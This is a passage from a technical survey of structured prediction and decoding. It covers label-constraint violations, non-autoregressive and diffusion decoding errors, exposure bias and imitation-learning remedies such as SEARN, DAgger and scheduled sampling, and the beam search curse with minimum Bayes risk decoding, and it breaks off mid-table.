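Violations are rarer when a model chooses exactly one label at each level of a hierarchy. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) measured how often image classifiers gave a specific label that contradicted their general one, such as labelling something as a particular model of tank but not as a tank. The rates were 7.8% on military vehicles, 3.0% on a subset of OpenImages and 1.2% on a subset of ImageNet.

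Kricheli and colleagues learned rules for detecting the classifier's errors, much as some defences detect attacks by checking for broken rules, and recovered the hierarchy from them instead of supplying it. Training with the recovered rules reduced the three rates to 5.4%, 1.7% and 1.1%. Like the road-scene penalties, this training guaranteed nothing about any single output.

### When each remedy helps

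Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, worked out when to expect a benefit from penalties in training and when from constrained inference, which applies the rule to a model's scores at decoding. Write R(f) for the error of a model f, and V(f) for its violation, the average probability it gives to outputs that break the rule. A penalty of strength ρ makes training minimise R(f) + ρV(f). The resulting model f_ρ satisfies

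R(f₀) ≤ R(f_ρ) ≤ R(f₀) + ρ × (V(f₀) − V_min)

where f₀ is the most accurate model in the class and V_min is the lowest violation any model in it achieves. If the most accurate model puts 5% of its probability on rule-breaking outputs and another model puts none there, a penalty with ρ = 1 can cost up to five percentage points of accuracy. This can happen even when the rule is true.

The benefit of the penalty is a smaller set of models to choose from, which makes a limited training set less likely to lead to a poor choice. The penalty is therefore worth using when data are scarce and the best available classifier rarely breaks the rule.

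Constrained inference needs something different: data whose correct answers rarely break the rule. It subtracts a number μ from the score of every rule-breaking output, and an infinite μ forbids such outputs altogether. Let V_data be the share of cases in which the right answer itself breaks the rule. Wang and colleagues prove that some positive μ improves the model if and only if V(f) > V_data. They measure improvement by cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the right answer, and show that it is at least

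V(f) × (1 − e^−μ) − μ × V_data

Suppose a model puts 20% of its probability on rule-breaking outputs, while 2% of the right answers break the rule. Setting μ to 2.3 divides the weight of each rule-breaking output by ten and guarantees an improvement of 0.18 − 0.046, or about 0.13. If the model put only 1% of its probability on rule-breaking outputs, any such correction would make it worse.

If the rule is always true, forbidding violations is best, and the average improvement in negative log probability equals the average semantic loss. In the road-user example, the probability of "pedestrian only" rises from 0.195 to 0.43, which lowers its negative log probability by 0.80, the semantic loss computed earlier.

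If a rule is wrong, strictly enforcing it gives the right answer a probability of zero whenever that answer breaks the rule, however strong the evidence. Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided this problem in ROAD-R by keeping only rules that every annotated box satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians don't always do so, and a detector that strictly enforced the rule could never report someone stepping into the road elsewhere. They also dropped "nothing can move both towards and away", a sensible rule that some annotations contradicted by mistake.

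The two remedies can also interfere with each other. A strong penalty leaves few violations to correct, so constrained inference may no longer help if the rule is sometimes wrong. Training with the constraint already in place has the opposite effect. The underlying model can put probability on invalid outputs without increasing the loss, because the constraint removes that probability. These theorems cover classification with a fixed list of classes, and Wang and colleagues leave structured outputs to future work. The ROAD-R results only partly fit the theorems, since a true rule still reduced accuracy when the solver did not use the detector's confidence.

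### Generating several tokens at once

The AB/CD problem arises in text generation when a model produces tokens in parallel. An autoregressive translator must produce each word before it can choose the next. To remove this delay, Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, predicted all the words simultaneously, each from the source sentence alone. They compare this to a panel of translators who each supply one word without hearing the others' choices.

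"Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. A model that predicts the two words independently and allows both translations must also allow "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". Gu and colleagues call this the multimodality problem. In longer sentences, according to *DePA* (2022), mixing several translations often causes repeated words, untranslated words and words translated in the wrong sense.

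Gu and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. Their model first predicts how many German words each English word will produce, so all positions share a plan. That plan doesn't distinguish "Danke schön" from "Vielen Dank", because both have two words. They therefore also used distillation, training the parallel model on the translations of an autoregressive model, which always translates a given sentence the same way. These translations were worse than the originals but more consistent.

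The resulting system translated about ten times faster than the autoregressive model and scored as little as 2.0 points lower on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Later work questioned how much speed such systems gain. *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation: It's Not as Fast as it Seems* (2022) is one example, and *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022), which shares its main title with the paper by Gu and colleagues, calls for comparisons against faster autoregressive baselines.

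Diffusion language models brought the problem back on a larger scale. Most start with every token masked. At each step, they predict all the masked tokens given those already fixed, then fix some of the predictions. They choose the tokens within a step independently of each other, so a model choosing between "New York" and "Mexico City" can write "New City".

Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, show that no amount of training removes this error. If a model produces all tokens in one step, its distribution differs from the true one by at least the total correlation,

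C = Σ_i H(y_i) − H(y₁, …, y_T)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. In the AB/CD example, each letter has one bit of uncertainty and the pair also has one, so C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. With more steps, the lowest achievable error falls or stays the same, and it reaches zero at one token per step.

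Copying a list has a total correlation of zero, because the input determines every token, and an ideal model can do it in one step. Shuffling a list does not, since no item may appear twice. The formula of Kang and colleagues gives these chances that an ideal model produces a valid shuffle of ten items when it fixes positions in random order:

| Tokens per step | Steps | Valid shuffles |
|---|---|---|
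| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 25% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.04% |

One safeguard is to fix only the tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold. This works for shuffling, where no item is likely at any position until one remains, so the model slows down to one token per step. It fails when the task is to replace one randomly chosen item of a list. In a list of ten, each item has a 90% chance of staying the same. With a threshold of 0.8 and greedy choice, the model fixes all ten at once and replaces nothing, so the output is certainly wrong even though each prediction is probably right.

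Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on lists of three to six customers in a queue. At one token per step, the model was nearly perfect at replacing a random customer but less than 50% accurate at replacing the one at a given position. As the number of tokens per step grew, accuracy on random replacement collapsed, while accuracy on specified replacement held steady. Accuracy on shuffling the list fell even faster, from near-perfect to zero. In ordinary writing, grammar scores were also nearly perfect at one token per step and fell as the model generated more tokens per step. They fell fastest when the model had to build a sentence from unrelated words, where each word choice depends most on the others.

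Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reversed lists of up to 20 names almost perfectly but increasingly failed to shuffle them. The autoregressive models in the comparison did better at shuffling than at reversing, as one would expect, since shuffling is the easier task.

After further training on the queue tasks, LLaDA 1.5 reached nearly 100% accuracy on all of them when decoding one token per step. Its accuracy on random replacement and shuffling still fell when it decoded tokens in parallel, as the theory predicts. Writing out intermediate reasoning first made the drop smaller, but it took eight times as many tokens, which defeats the purpose of a faster decoder. Two methods that let the model mask and revise earlier tokens without further training brought no improvement.

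Thresholds gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than a fixed number of tokens per step, but no single threshold suited every task. When Kang and colleagues picked the best threshold for each input with hindsight, decoding was considerably faster at comparable accuracy. In practice, a decoder would have to predict how strongly several tokens depend on each other before committing to them.

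## Mistakes that cause further mistakes (2006 to 2022)

An autoregressive model avoids the contradictions of parallel decoding, but one wrong token can lead to others. For a 2006 workshop, Matti Kääriäinen calculated how many errors this can cause, and *Search-based Structured Prediction* presents his result as a theorem.

### Quadratic growth

Suppose a model assigns binary labels in order, each from the current input and the previous label, and is wrong with probability e when the previous label is correct. Once it has to rely on its own previous labels, the expected number of mistakes in T labels can be

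T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)) / (4e) + 1/2

For e = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 29 mistakes, compared with one if the same model were given the correct previous labels.

The formula fits the task of tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of binary digits is odd or even. The model repeats its previous answer when the next digit is 0 and reverses it when the digit is 1. After one slip, every answer is wrong until a second slip cancels the first. Answer number t is therefore wrong if the model has slipped an odd number of times, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2e)^t)/2, and summing this over all T answers gives the formula. In a very long string, about half the answers are wrong, which is no better than guessing.

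When slips are rare, a second slip seldom cancels the first, and the total number of mistakes is close to eT²/2. With e = 0.0001, the model makes about 0.5 mistakes in 100 labels and about 2 in 200, so doubling the length quadruples the mistakes, an effect called error compounding.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on it. Imitation learning trains a machine to copy an expert, for example to steer a car from recordings of a driver. The learner is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Text generation fits this description if the state is the prefix and the action is the next token, and teacher forcing then amounts to copying the expert in states that the expert reached. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of those states, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1, then

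J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is at most Tε. After that it is in unfamiliar states, where nothing limits its error rate, and it can lose at most 1 on each of the T steps.

No better bound holds in general. Imagine a learner that can only go wrong at the first step, does so with probability Tε, and has no way back. Its error rate averaged over the expert's T steps is ε, but when it errs it pays the full cost of T. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, it fails at the first step 10% of the time and makes 10 mistakes on average. If mistakes had no consequences, the average would be 0.1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as min{H, εH²}, with H for the horizon, since nobody can make more than H mistakes in H steps. (Later work found conditions under which the loss does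 not grow with the horizon at all.)

### SEARN

The quadratic bound depends on the model having no experience of its own mistakes, so the obvious remedy is on-policy training, which trains the model on outputs it has produced itself. *Search-based Structured Prediction*, by Hal Daumé, John Langford and Daniel Marcu, introduced SEARN, an algorithm that trains models this way.

SEARN starts from a policy that reads the right answers off the training labels. In each round, it runs the current policy over the training data. At every decision, it tries each possible action, lets the current policy finish the output, and measures the resulting loss. An action's extra loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best action. In "Book flights early", suppose the policy has already mislabelled "Book" as a noun. Tagging "flights" as a noun then leads to one wrong tag in total, and tagging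 it as a verb leads to two, so the extra losses are 0 and 1. A classifier trained on such examples, including those that follow a mistake, learns to choose actions with low extra loss.

At each decision, the next policy uses the new classifier with a small probability β and otherwise uses the old policy. Over many rounds, the policy relies less and less on the training labels, until SEARN can drop them.

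The theorem behind SEARN bounds the final loss by

L(initial policy) + 2T ℓ ln T + (1 + ln T) c / T

where ℓ is the average cost of the learned classifiers' choices and c is the largest possible loss of an output, on average. This is nearly linear in T, but two things make it weaker than it looks. The proof requires β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, about 48,000 for a 20-word sentence. (In their experiments, Daumé, Langford and Marcu instead chose β on held-out data, since a new classifier usually agrees with the old policy.) Also, ℓ counts the loss on the finished output, so in a task where one wrong choice ruins everything after it, ℓ itself can grow with T.

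On a standard set of handwritten words, SEARN raised the share of correct letters from 82.4% to 90.6% with a linear classifier and a beam of ten. The baseline ignored neighbouring letters, so the gain comes from both using them and training on-policy. In syntactic chunking, which splits a sentence into phrases, a conditional random field scored slightly higher than SEARN, with an F1 of 94.8% against 94.5%.

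### DAgger and the cost of recovery

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, simplified the procedure. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), returns a single model and not a random mixture of many. It works as follows:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first model to copy it.
2. Run the model and record every state it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
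3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new model on everything.
5. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the model that does best on held-out data.

In early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions in step 2, because a poor first model may reach states that a better one never would. Much later, researchers applied the same loop to language models by having a large model correct text that a smaller one had written.

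Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space. A model trained only on a human's laps kept falling off. Training on more laps didn't help, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to return to the middle of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the model never fell. In a Super Mario game, a model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further away, so its play contained no example of getting unstuck.

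With enough rounds, the guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u T ε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single model on all the states collected in N rounds. The recovery cost u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With T = 100 and ε_N = 1%, the middle term is 1 if u = 1, and 5 if u = 5. If an action can't be undone, such as driving off a cliff, u can be close to T. The middle term is then about 100, and DAgger's bound is no better than the quadratic one.

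For a tagger under Hamming loss, u is at most 1, since an expert who took over would get all the remaining tags right. The tagger can still do badly if ε_N is large. In the odd-or-even task, u is also 1, but a model whose only inputs are the current digit and its own previous answer cannot distinguish a wrong running total from a right one. Retraining cannot fix this because the model also needs the earlier digits as input, and ε_N approaches one half over a long string. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* makes the stronger claim that, in the worst case, DAgger and other methods that query an expert cannot improve on plain copying.

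The handwriting experiment by Ross and colleagues separates the two benefits that SEARN's result combined. The dataset contains about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. The researchers trained the models on nine tenths of the data and tested them on the rest, using each tenth once as the test set. All the models used linear classifiers to predict each word's letters greedily from left to right.

| Training | Letters correct |
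|---|---|
| Each letter predicted independently | 82% |
| Previous letter as an input, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the model's own previous letter | 85.5% |

Adding the previous letter as an input raised accuracy by 1.6 points with teacher forcing, and training the model on its own predictions with DAgger added another 1.9. The gains are modest, but errors have little opportunity to compound, because the words average eight letters and the image of each letter gives the model a new chance to recover. SEARN did about as well as DAgger when it replaced the old policy completely (β = 1) or almost completely, but clearly worse with β = 0.1. In the Mario game, replacing the policy completely made SEARN unstable. Ross and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that, in handwriting recognition, little of the input depends on the model's own predictions.

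### Scheduled sampling

By 2015, recurrent neural networks were generating captions and translations, and researchers trained them almost entirely with teacher forcing. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed a version of on-policy training that needs little extra computation. Before each prediction in training, the network receives the correct previous token with probability p, and otherwise receives one it generated itself. Training starts with p = 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and p falls gradually because an untrained network's own tokens would be gibberish.

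Scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score on a captioning task from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge with a system that used it. On a parsing task, it raised F1 from 86.5% to 88.1%. The schedule was essential, because a captioner trained always on its own tokens reached a BLEU score of only 11.2, and a parser trained that way often produced invalid trees.

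It is less clear that the gains came from learning to handle mistakes. Feeding in random words instead of the network's own predictions still raised the captioning score to 29.2, so some of the benefit may come from adding noise, a common way to prevent overfitting. Bengio and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the parsing gain came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and use. As *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* points out, the method also forces training to proceed one token at a time, because each training prefix depends on tokens the network has just generated.

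DAgger trains the model on the expert's action for the state the model has actually reached, whereas scheduled sampling always uses the token at the same position in the reference text. In handwriting recognition, these two targets are the same, because the fifth letter of a word does not depend on the model's prediction for the fourth. In free text, they can be very different. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a reference that reads "I took a long walk" and a model that has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so scheduled sampling trains the model to write "I took a walk walk".

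Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this is a flaw in the objective itself. Consider an output of two symbols. If the first symbol comes from the data, training teaches the model the correct distribution of the second symbol given the first. If the first symbol comes from the model, it has no connection to the second symbol in the data, so the best the model can do is to learn how common each second symbol is overall. The objective is a weighted average of the two:

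p × (match the second symbol given the first) + (1 − p) × (match the second symbol regardless of the first)

Suppose again that the only valid outputs are AB and CD, equally likely. With p = 0.5, the best prediction after A is B with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25, so a quarter of the model's outputs are invalid. As p approaches 0, half are invalid, as if the model had predicted the two letters independently. More data and a larger network don't fix this. Teacher forcing, by contrast, recovers the true distribution with enough data and a flexible enough model.

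In the limit, scheduled sampling therefore teaches a model to recover from bad prefixes by ignoring all prefixes. Huszár guessed that it had worked in practice because nobody had trained to convergence, and early stopping and the schedule had happened to produce a better model. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts the objection and proposes an adversarial alternative, in which the training signal comes from a second network, the discriminator, that must also be trained.

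Huszár also doubted the diagnosis. Maximum likelihood, the objective behind teacher forcing, heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data. A model too simple to fit the data exactly therefore spreads its probability widely, even over text nobody would write. Such a model produces strange samples even if its own prefixes add no further errors.

### Rewarding whole outputs

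Ranzato and colleagues, who named exposure bias, dropped the token-by-token target for the part of the output that the model writes itself. Their method, MIXER, scores the complete output with the test metric, which is BLEU for translations and captions and ROUGE for summaries. ROUGE measures how many of a reference summary's word pairs appear in the output. MIXER then applies REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes every word choice in an output more likely if the output scores better than expected and less likely if it scores worse. The "walk walk" problem disappears because no reference word has to line up with a position.

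REINFORCE alone failed completely, because a random network with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words almost never produces an output that receives a reward. MIXER therefore starts with teacher forcing. It then trains the last two or three words of each output with REINFORCE, and adds a few more words at a time until the model generates the whole output itself.

The table gives the scores with greedy decoding. The first row is in ROUGE and the others in BLEU.

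| Task | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translation | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captioning | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER with greedy decoding also beat teacher forcing with beam search on two of the three tasks, and it was at least ten times faster than beam search with a beam width of ten.

MIXER changes both the prefixes and the objective, so its gains are weak evidence about exposure bias alone. Scheduled sampling, which changes mainly the prefixes, achieved most of MIXER's gain in translation but made summaries worse. This suggests that MIXER's gain in summarisation came from the objective. A summariser that MIXER trained for ROUGE scored 5.8 in BLEU, below the 8.2 of teacher forcing, while one trained for BLEU scored 9.3. These scores support the same reading, because the models improved on the metric they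 were trained for without necessarily making fewer mistakes.

### Whether text models recover

All this work assumed that exposure bias seriously harms generated text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; it appeared in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) tested that assumption directly. If a model's own prefixes are the problem, the model should generate much better text after a prefix written by people, and the advantage should grow with prefix length.

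Tianxing He and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue prefixes written by people and prefixes it had generated itself. They divided the quality of the continuations of human prefixes by the quality of the continuations of model prefixes, so a ratio of 1 means no exposure bias. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio was at most about 1.01 on every metric and did not grow meaningfully with length. Human raters also found little difference. After 60-word prefixes, they rated the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 when people had written the prefix and 3.59 when the model had.

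In a second test, He and colleagues studied predictions of a single next word. This required knowing the true probabilities, so they treated one trained model as the truth and trained a smaller model on text the first had generated. They measured how far the smaller model's predictions were from the true probabilities, both after prefixes it had generated itself and after true prefixes. The distance was typically only 1% or 2% greater after its own prefixes.

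The measurements did respond to real damage, since the distance rose by almost 90% when He and colleagues shuffled the words of the prefix. But if the model then generated text freely for a while, the quality of its text returned towards normal. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts the build-up of errors. They also acknowledge that a low ratio doesn't mean good text, since a model whose output didn't depend on its prefix would also have a low ratio.

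Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion using the theory of imitation learning. They had GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia played the expert. At each step they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, and added it up along the text that GPT-2 had written. Without compounding, the sum over l steps would be lε, where ε is the average divergence on real text. They defined the excess error as

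(measured sum − lε) / lε

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total grew faster than linearly. Arora and colleagues call this growth near-quadratic. The excess was 61% with greedy decoding, 70% with a beam of five and 39% with sampling. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, does not capture this because it is measured only on real text.

"Near-quadratic" overstates the effect. An excess of 61% means the error is 1.6 times what would be expected without compounding, while the quadratic bound would allow it to be several hundred times as large at this length. The bound also assumes a loss of at most 1 per step, but the divergence is unbounded, so the evidence for the effect is the measured curve rather than the theorem.

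The evidence linking excess error to poor text is suggestive but not conclusive. Greedy decoding and beam search had more excess error than sampling and produced far more repetition. However, the choice of decoder can cause repetition directly, and beam search produced less repetition than greedy decoding despite having more excess error.

Arora and colleagues' excess of 39% with sampling means that the average error per step was 1.39 times as high on GPT-2's own text as on real text. He and colleagues' second test measured nearly the same ratio and found about 1.02, so the disagreement does not arise simply because one study measured the error at one point and the other the accumulated total. He and colleagues' prefixes were at most about 100 words long, which may have been too short to reveal a slow drift. They also used measures of distance that have a maximum, whereas the Kullback–Leibler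 divergence can become very large when a model gives almost no probability to a word that the expert expects, as it might when it is stuck in a loop. And they tested only sampling, not greedy decoding or beam search, where Arora and colleagues found the largest excess.

The results also depend on the expert. He and colleagues knew the true probabilities exactly, but Arora and colleagues used a model that had learned from real text, so its probabilities may be inaccurate after strange, repetitive prefixes. Part of the measured growth could also come from GPT-2 drifting away from the style of Wikipedia, which only the expert had specifically trained on. On this evidence, exposure bias in ordinary sampled text looks small over about a hundred words, but it may well be substantial over several hundred words and with greedy or beam decoding.

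### Audio tokens

The effect is much clearer in audio. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from recorded speech. A codec turns the recording into tokens, the model predicts the tokens of the clean version, and the codec turns these back into sound. To measure intelligibility, they used a speech recogniser to transcribe the cleaned recording and a truly clean one, then counted the words that differed.

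The table gives the percentage of differing words for three ways of turning speech into tokens. EnCodec and DAC keep the acoustic detail, while WavLM keeps mainly the linguistic content. The last column shows the result of switching off teacher forcing for the final five passes through the training data.

| Tokens | Correct prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes, after final training without teacher forcing |
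|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 |
| WavLM | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

With EnCodec and DAC, the error rate doubled when the model had to rely on its own output. Some increase would occur even without exposure bias, because the correct earlier tokens give the model extra information about the clean speech. But five passes of training on its own output removed 70% of the increase for EnCodec and 85% for DAC, so most of the increase came from exposure bias. Before this training, the EnCodec model had a higher error rate than a model that predicted every time step independently (30.2%), so relying on its own earlier output did more harm than good.

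Della Libera and colleagues attribute the larger gap for EnCodec and DAC to the number of tokens. These codecs describe each moment of sound with four tokens, which the model predicts in parallel, and one wrong token is enough to spoil the prefix. The task probably matters too. A story can continue sensibly after an odd sentence, but a noisy recording has only one correct clean version, so a model that drifts from it cannot make up for the error by continuing in some other plausible way.

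## When the most probable output is a bad one (from 2017)

Beam search keeps several prefixes at once, so it can abandon one that begins with a mistake. A wider beam should give more protection against early errors, but in neural translation it helps only up to a point, and then the translations get worse. In earlier statistical translation systems, wider beams typically improved translations, with diminishing returns.

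### Wider beams, worse translations

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how beam width affects translation quality for eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. With wider beams than the best one, BLEU fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter. Length normalisation, which divides an output's log probability by its length, moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for nearly all pairs, but quality still dropped with wider beams.

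The problem is usually called the beam search curse, after *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018). In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000. The system lost more than 20 BLEU points, and 37.3% of its translations were empty. Adding a tuned bonus for each word recovered the loss, although a narrower beam with the same kind of bonus still did slightly better.

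### Searching exactly

Beam search is approximate even with a beam of 1,000, so search errors could have caused the empty translations. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, ruled this out by finding the most probable translation of every sentence in a test set.

Their method works because each new token multiplies an output's probability by a number below one, so no continuation can be more probable than its prefix. Beam search first supplies a complete translation, whose probability becomes the threshold. The algorithm then extends one prefix at a time as far as it can, abandoning a prefix once its probability falls below the threshold. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold. It also tries the end marker first at every prefix, which often raises the threshold early and reduces the search. The method is too slow for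 everyday translation, but it is guaranteed to find the mode, the single most probable output.

The test set had 2,169 English sentences to translate into German.

| Search | BLEU | Mode missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, it nearly always was. With a larger and better model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of sentences. Greedy and beam search produced usable translations only because they so often failed to find the most probable one.

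Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source, many were still only 30% to 50% as long. But when they required the same length as beam search's translation, exact search matched beam search's BLEU score, so for this model nearly all the damage came from length.

### One bad output against thousands of good ones

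The empty translation can be a model's most probable output even if the model almost never produces it. The probability of an output of T tokens is the product of T factors, while the probability of the empty output is a single factor, the probability of stopping immediately.

Suppose a translation needs twelve words and two words are equally good at each position. The model gives each of these words a probability of 0.495, and it gives stopping before the first word a probability of 0.001. There are 2^12 = 4,096 good translations. Their probabilities add up to 0.99^12, or 89%, but each has a probability of only 0.495^12, or about 0.02%. The empty translation has a probability of 0.1%, which makes it more than four times as probable as any good one. Exact search would therefore always return the empty translation, even though sampling would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

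In the same example, a narrow beam avoids returning the empty translation. After nine words there are 512 good prefixes, each with a probability of 0.0018, so all of them still rank above the empty translation. After ten words, each good prefix has a probability of 0.0009, and the empty translation ranks first. If every bad word is less probable than stopping, a beam of 512 or fewer drops the empty translation before that happens, while a beam of 513 keeps it and returns it.

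Better training does not necessarily prevent the most probable output from being bad. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) considers a model that has learned its data perfectly, where a fraction ε of the training examples have one of ten bad outputs. If an input has 20 good outputs, the most probable output is good as long as ε is below one third. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 good abstracts, and then ε would have to be below 8 × 10^−30, which is lower than in any real dataset.

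### The model, the training or the search for the mode

One possible cause is local normalisation. At the first step, a translation model must divide its probability between stopping and all longer translations together, and Murray and Chiang point out that the longer translations' share is hard to estimate. Some researchers equate this with label bias, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object that label bias arises when a model lacks access to the whole input, and a translation model has access to the whole source sentence at every step. I think they are right about label bias, but a real network may still not learn the first step's probabilities accurately.

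Others blame training that spreads probability too widely. Researchers usually train translation models with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others, and noisy data can have a similar effect. But Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained without label smoothing in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022), and BLEU still peaked at a beam size of 4 and then fell sharply.

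They also trained the same kind of network to correct grammar, where an input has few acceptable outputs. Its performance levelled off with wider beams instead of falling, and beams wider than 10 always found the most probable output. On average, the most probable correction held 40% of the probability, whereas in translation even the 1,000 most probable outputs together rarely held half. Both networks were locally normalised, so local normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, and the number of acceptable outputs matters a great deal.

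Eikema and Aziz blame the decision to search for the mode, arguing that it is a poor basis for judging a model because the model almost never produces it. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The empty translation appeared among the samples for 3% to 33% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once per sentence. On held-out training data, samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter.

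This defense is a little too generous to the models. In translation into German, a typical sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search scored 34.9. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida's thesis, accepts that the mode has little probability but still examines why it is bad. In the twelve-word example, each good translation is even less probable than the empty one, so low probability alone cannot explain why the mode is bad. The explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Having many acceptable outputs makes each one improbable, imperfect data or training leaves some probability on a bad output, and a search for the most probable output finds the bad one.

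### Why a narrow beam works

If beam search succeeds by failing to find the mode, it must be finding something else that is worth having. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, tried to identify it. They define the surprisal of a token as u_t = −log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens) and search for the output that maximises

log p(y | x) − λ × Σ_t (u_t − lowest possible u_t)²

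The penalty grows when a step uses a token much less probable than the best one available. With λ = 0, decoding searches for the mode, the most probable output. As λ approaches infinity, decoding becomes greedy search, and a version for sets of outputs becomes beam search.

In the twelve-word example, the empty translation has a total surprisal of 6.9 and each good one has 8.4, so the empty one ranks first when λ = 0. But stopping immediately has a surprisal 6.2 higher than the best first word, which adds a penalty of 6.2² × λ, or about 38λ. The good translations have no penalty, so setting λ to 0.05 is enough to rank them above the empty one.

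Meister and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that people prefer sentences whose information is spread evenly. On an English–French test, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 and 14.7 at 500. With penalties that encourage evenness, it still scored about 36 at 500. However, the penalties that measured evenness most directly, such as the variance of the surprisals, worked least well. I think this supports the view that a narrow beam helps mainly by avoiding very improbable single steps, more than it supports evenness itself.

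### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Eikema and Aziz proposed replacing the search for the mode with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method that earlier translation systems had used. It chooses the output h that is most similar, on average, to what the model might produce:

y* = argmax over h of Σ_y p(y | x) × u(y, h)

The utility u(y, h) measures how good h would be if y were the right answer. Since nobody can sum over every output, Eikema and Aziz draw S samples y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ˢ⁾ and use them both as the candidates and as stand-ins for the right answer:

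y* = argmax over sampled h of (1/S) × Σ_s u(y⁽ˢ⁾, h)

Suppose that of 20 sampled translations, 8 are empty, 7 read "Thank you very much" and 5 read "Thank you so much". Let the utility be the share of words that two outputs have in common, which is 1 for identical outputs, 0.75 for the two thank-yous, and 0 for either of them and the empty output.

| Candidate | Share of samples | Average utility |
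|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Thank you very much | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.54 |
| Thank you so much | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.51 |

The empty output is the most common, but MBR chooses "Thank you very much" because the two thank-yous are similar, so each raises the other's expected utility. If the utility were exact match (1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise), MBR would choose the most common output.

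The drawback is cost. Each sample has to be compared with every other, so 30 samples need about 900 comparisons and 1,024 need about a million. With 30 samples, Eikema and Aziz got these METEOR scores:

| Language pairs | Beam search | One sample | MBR | Best of the 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
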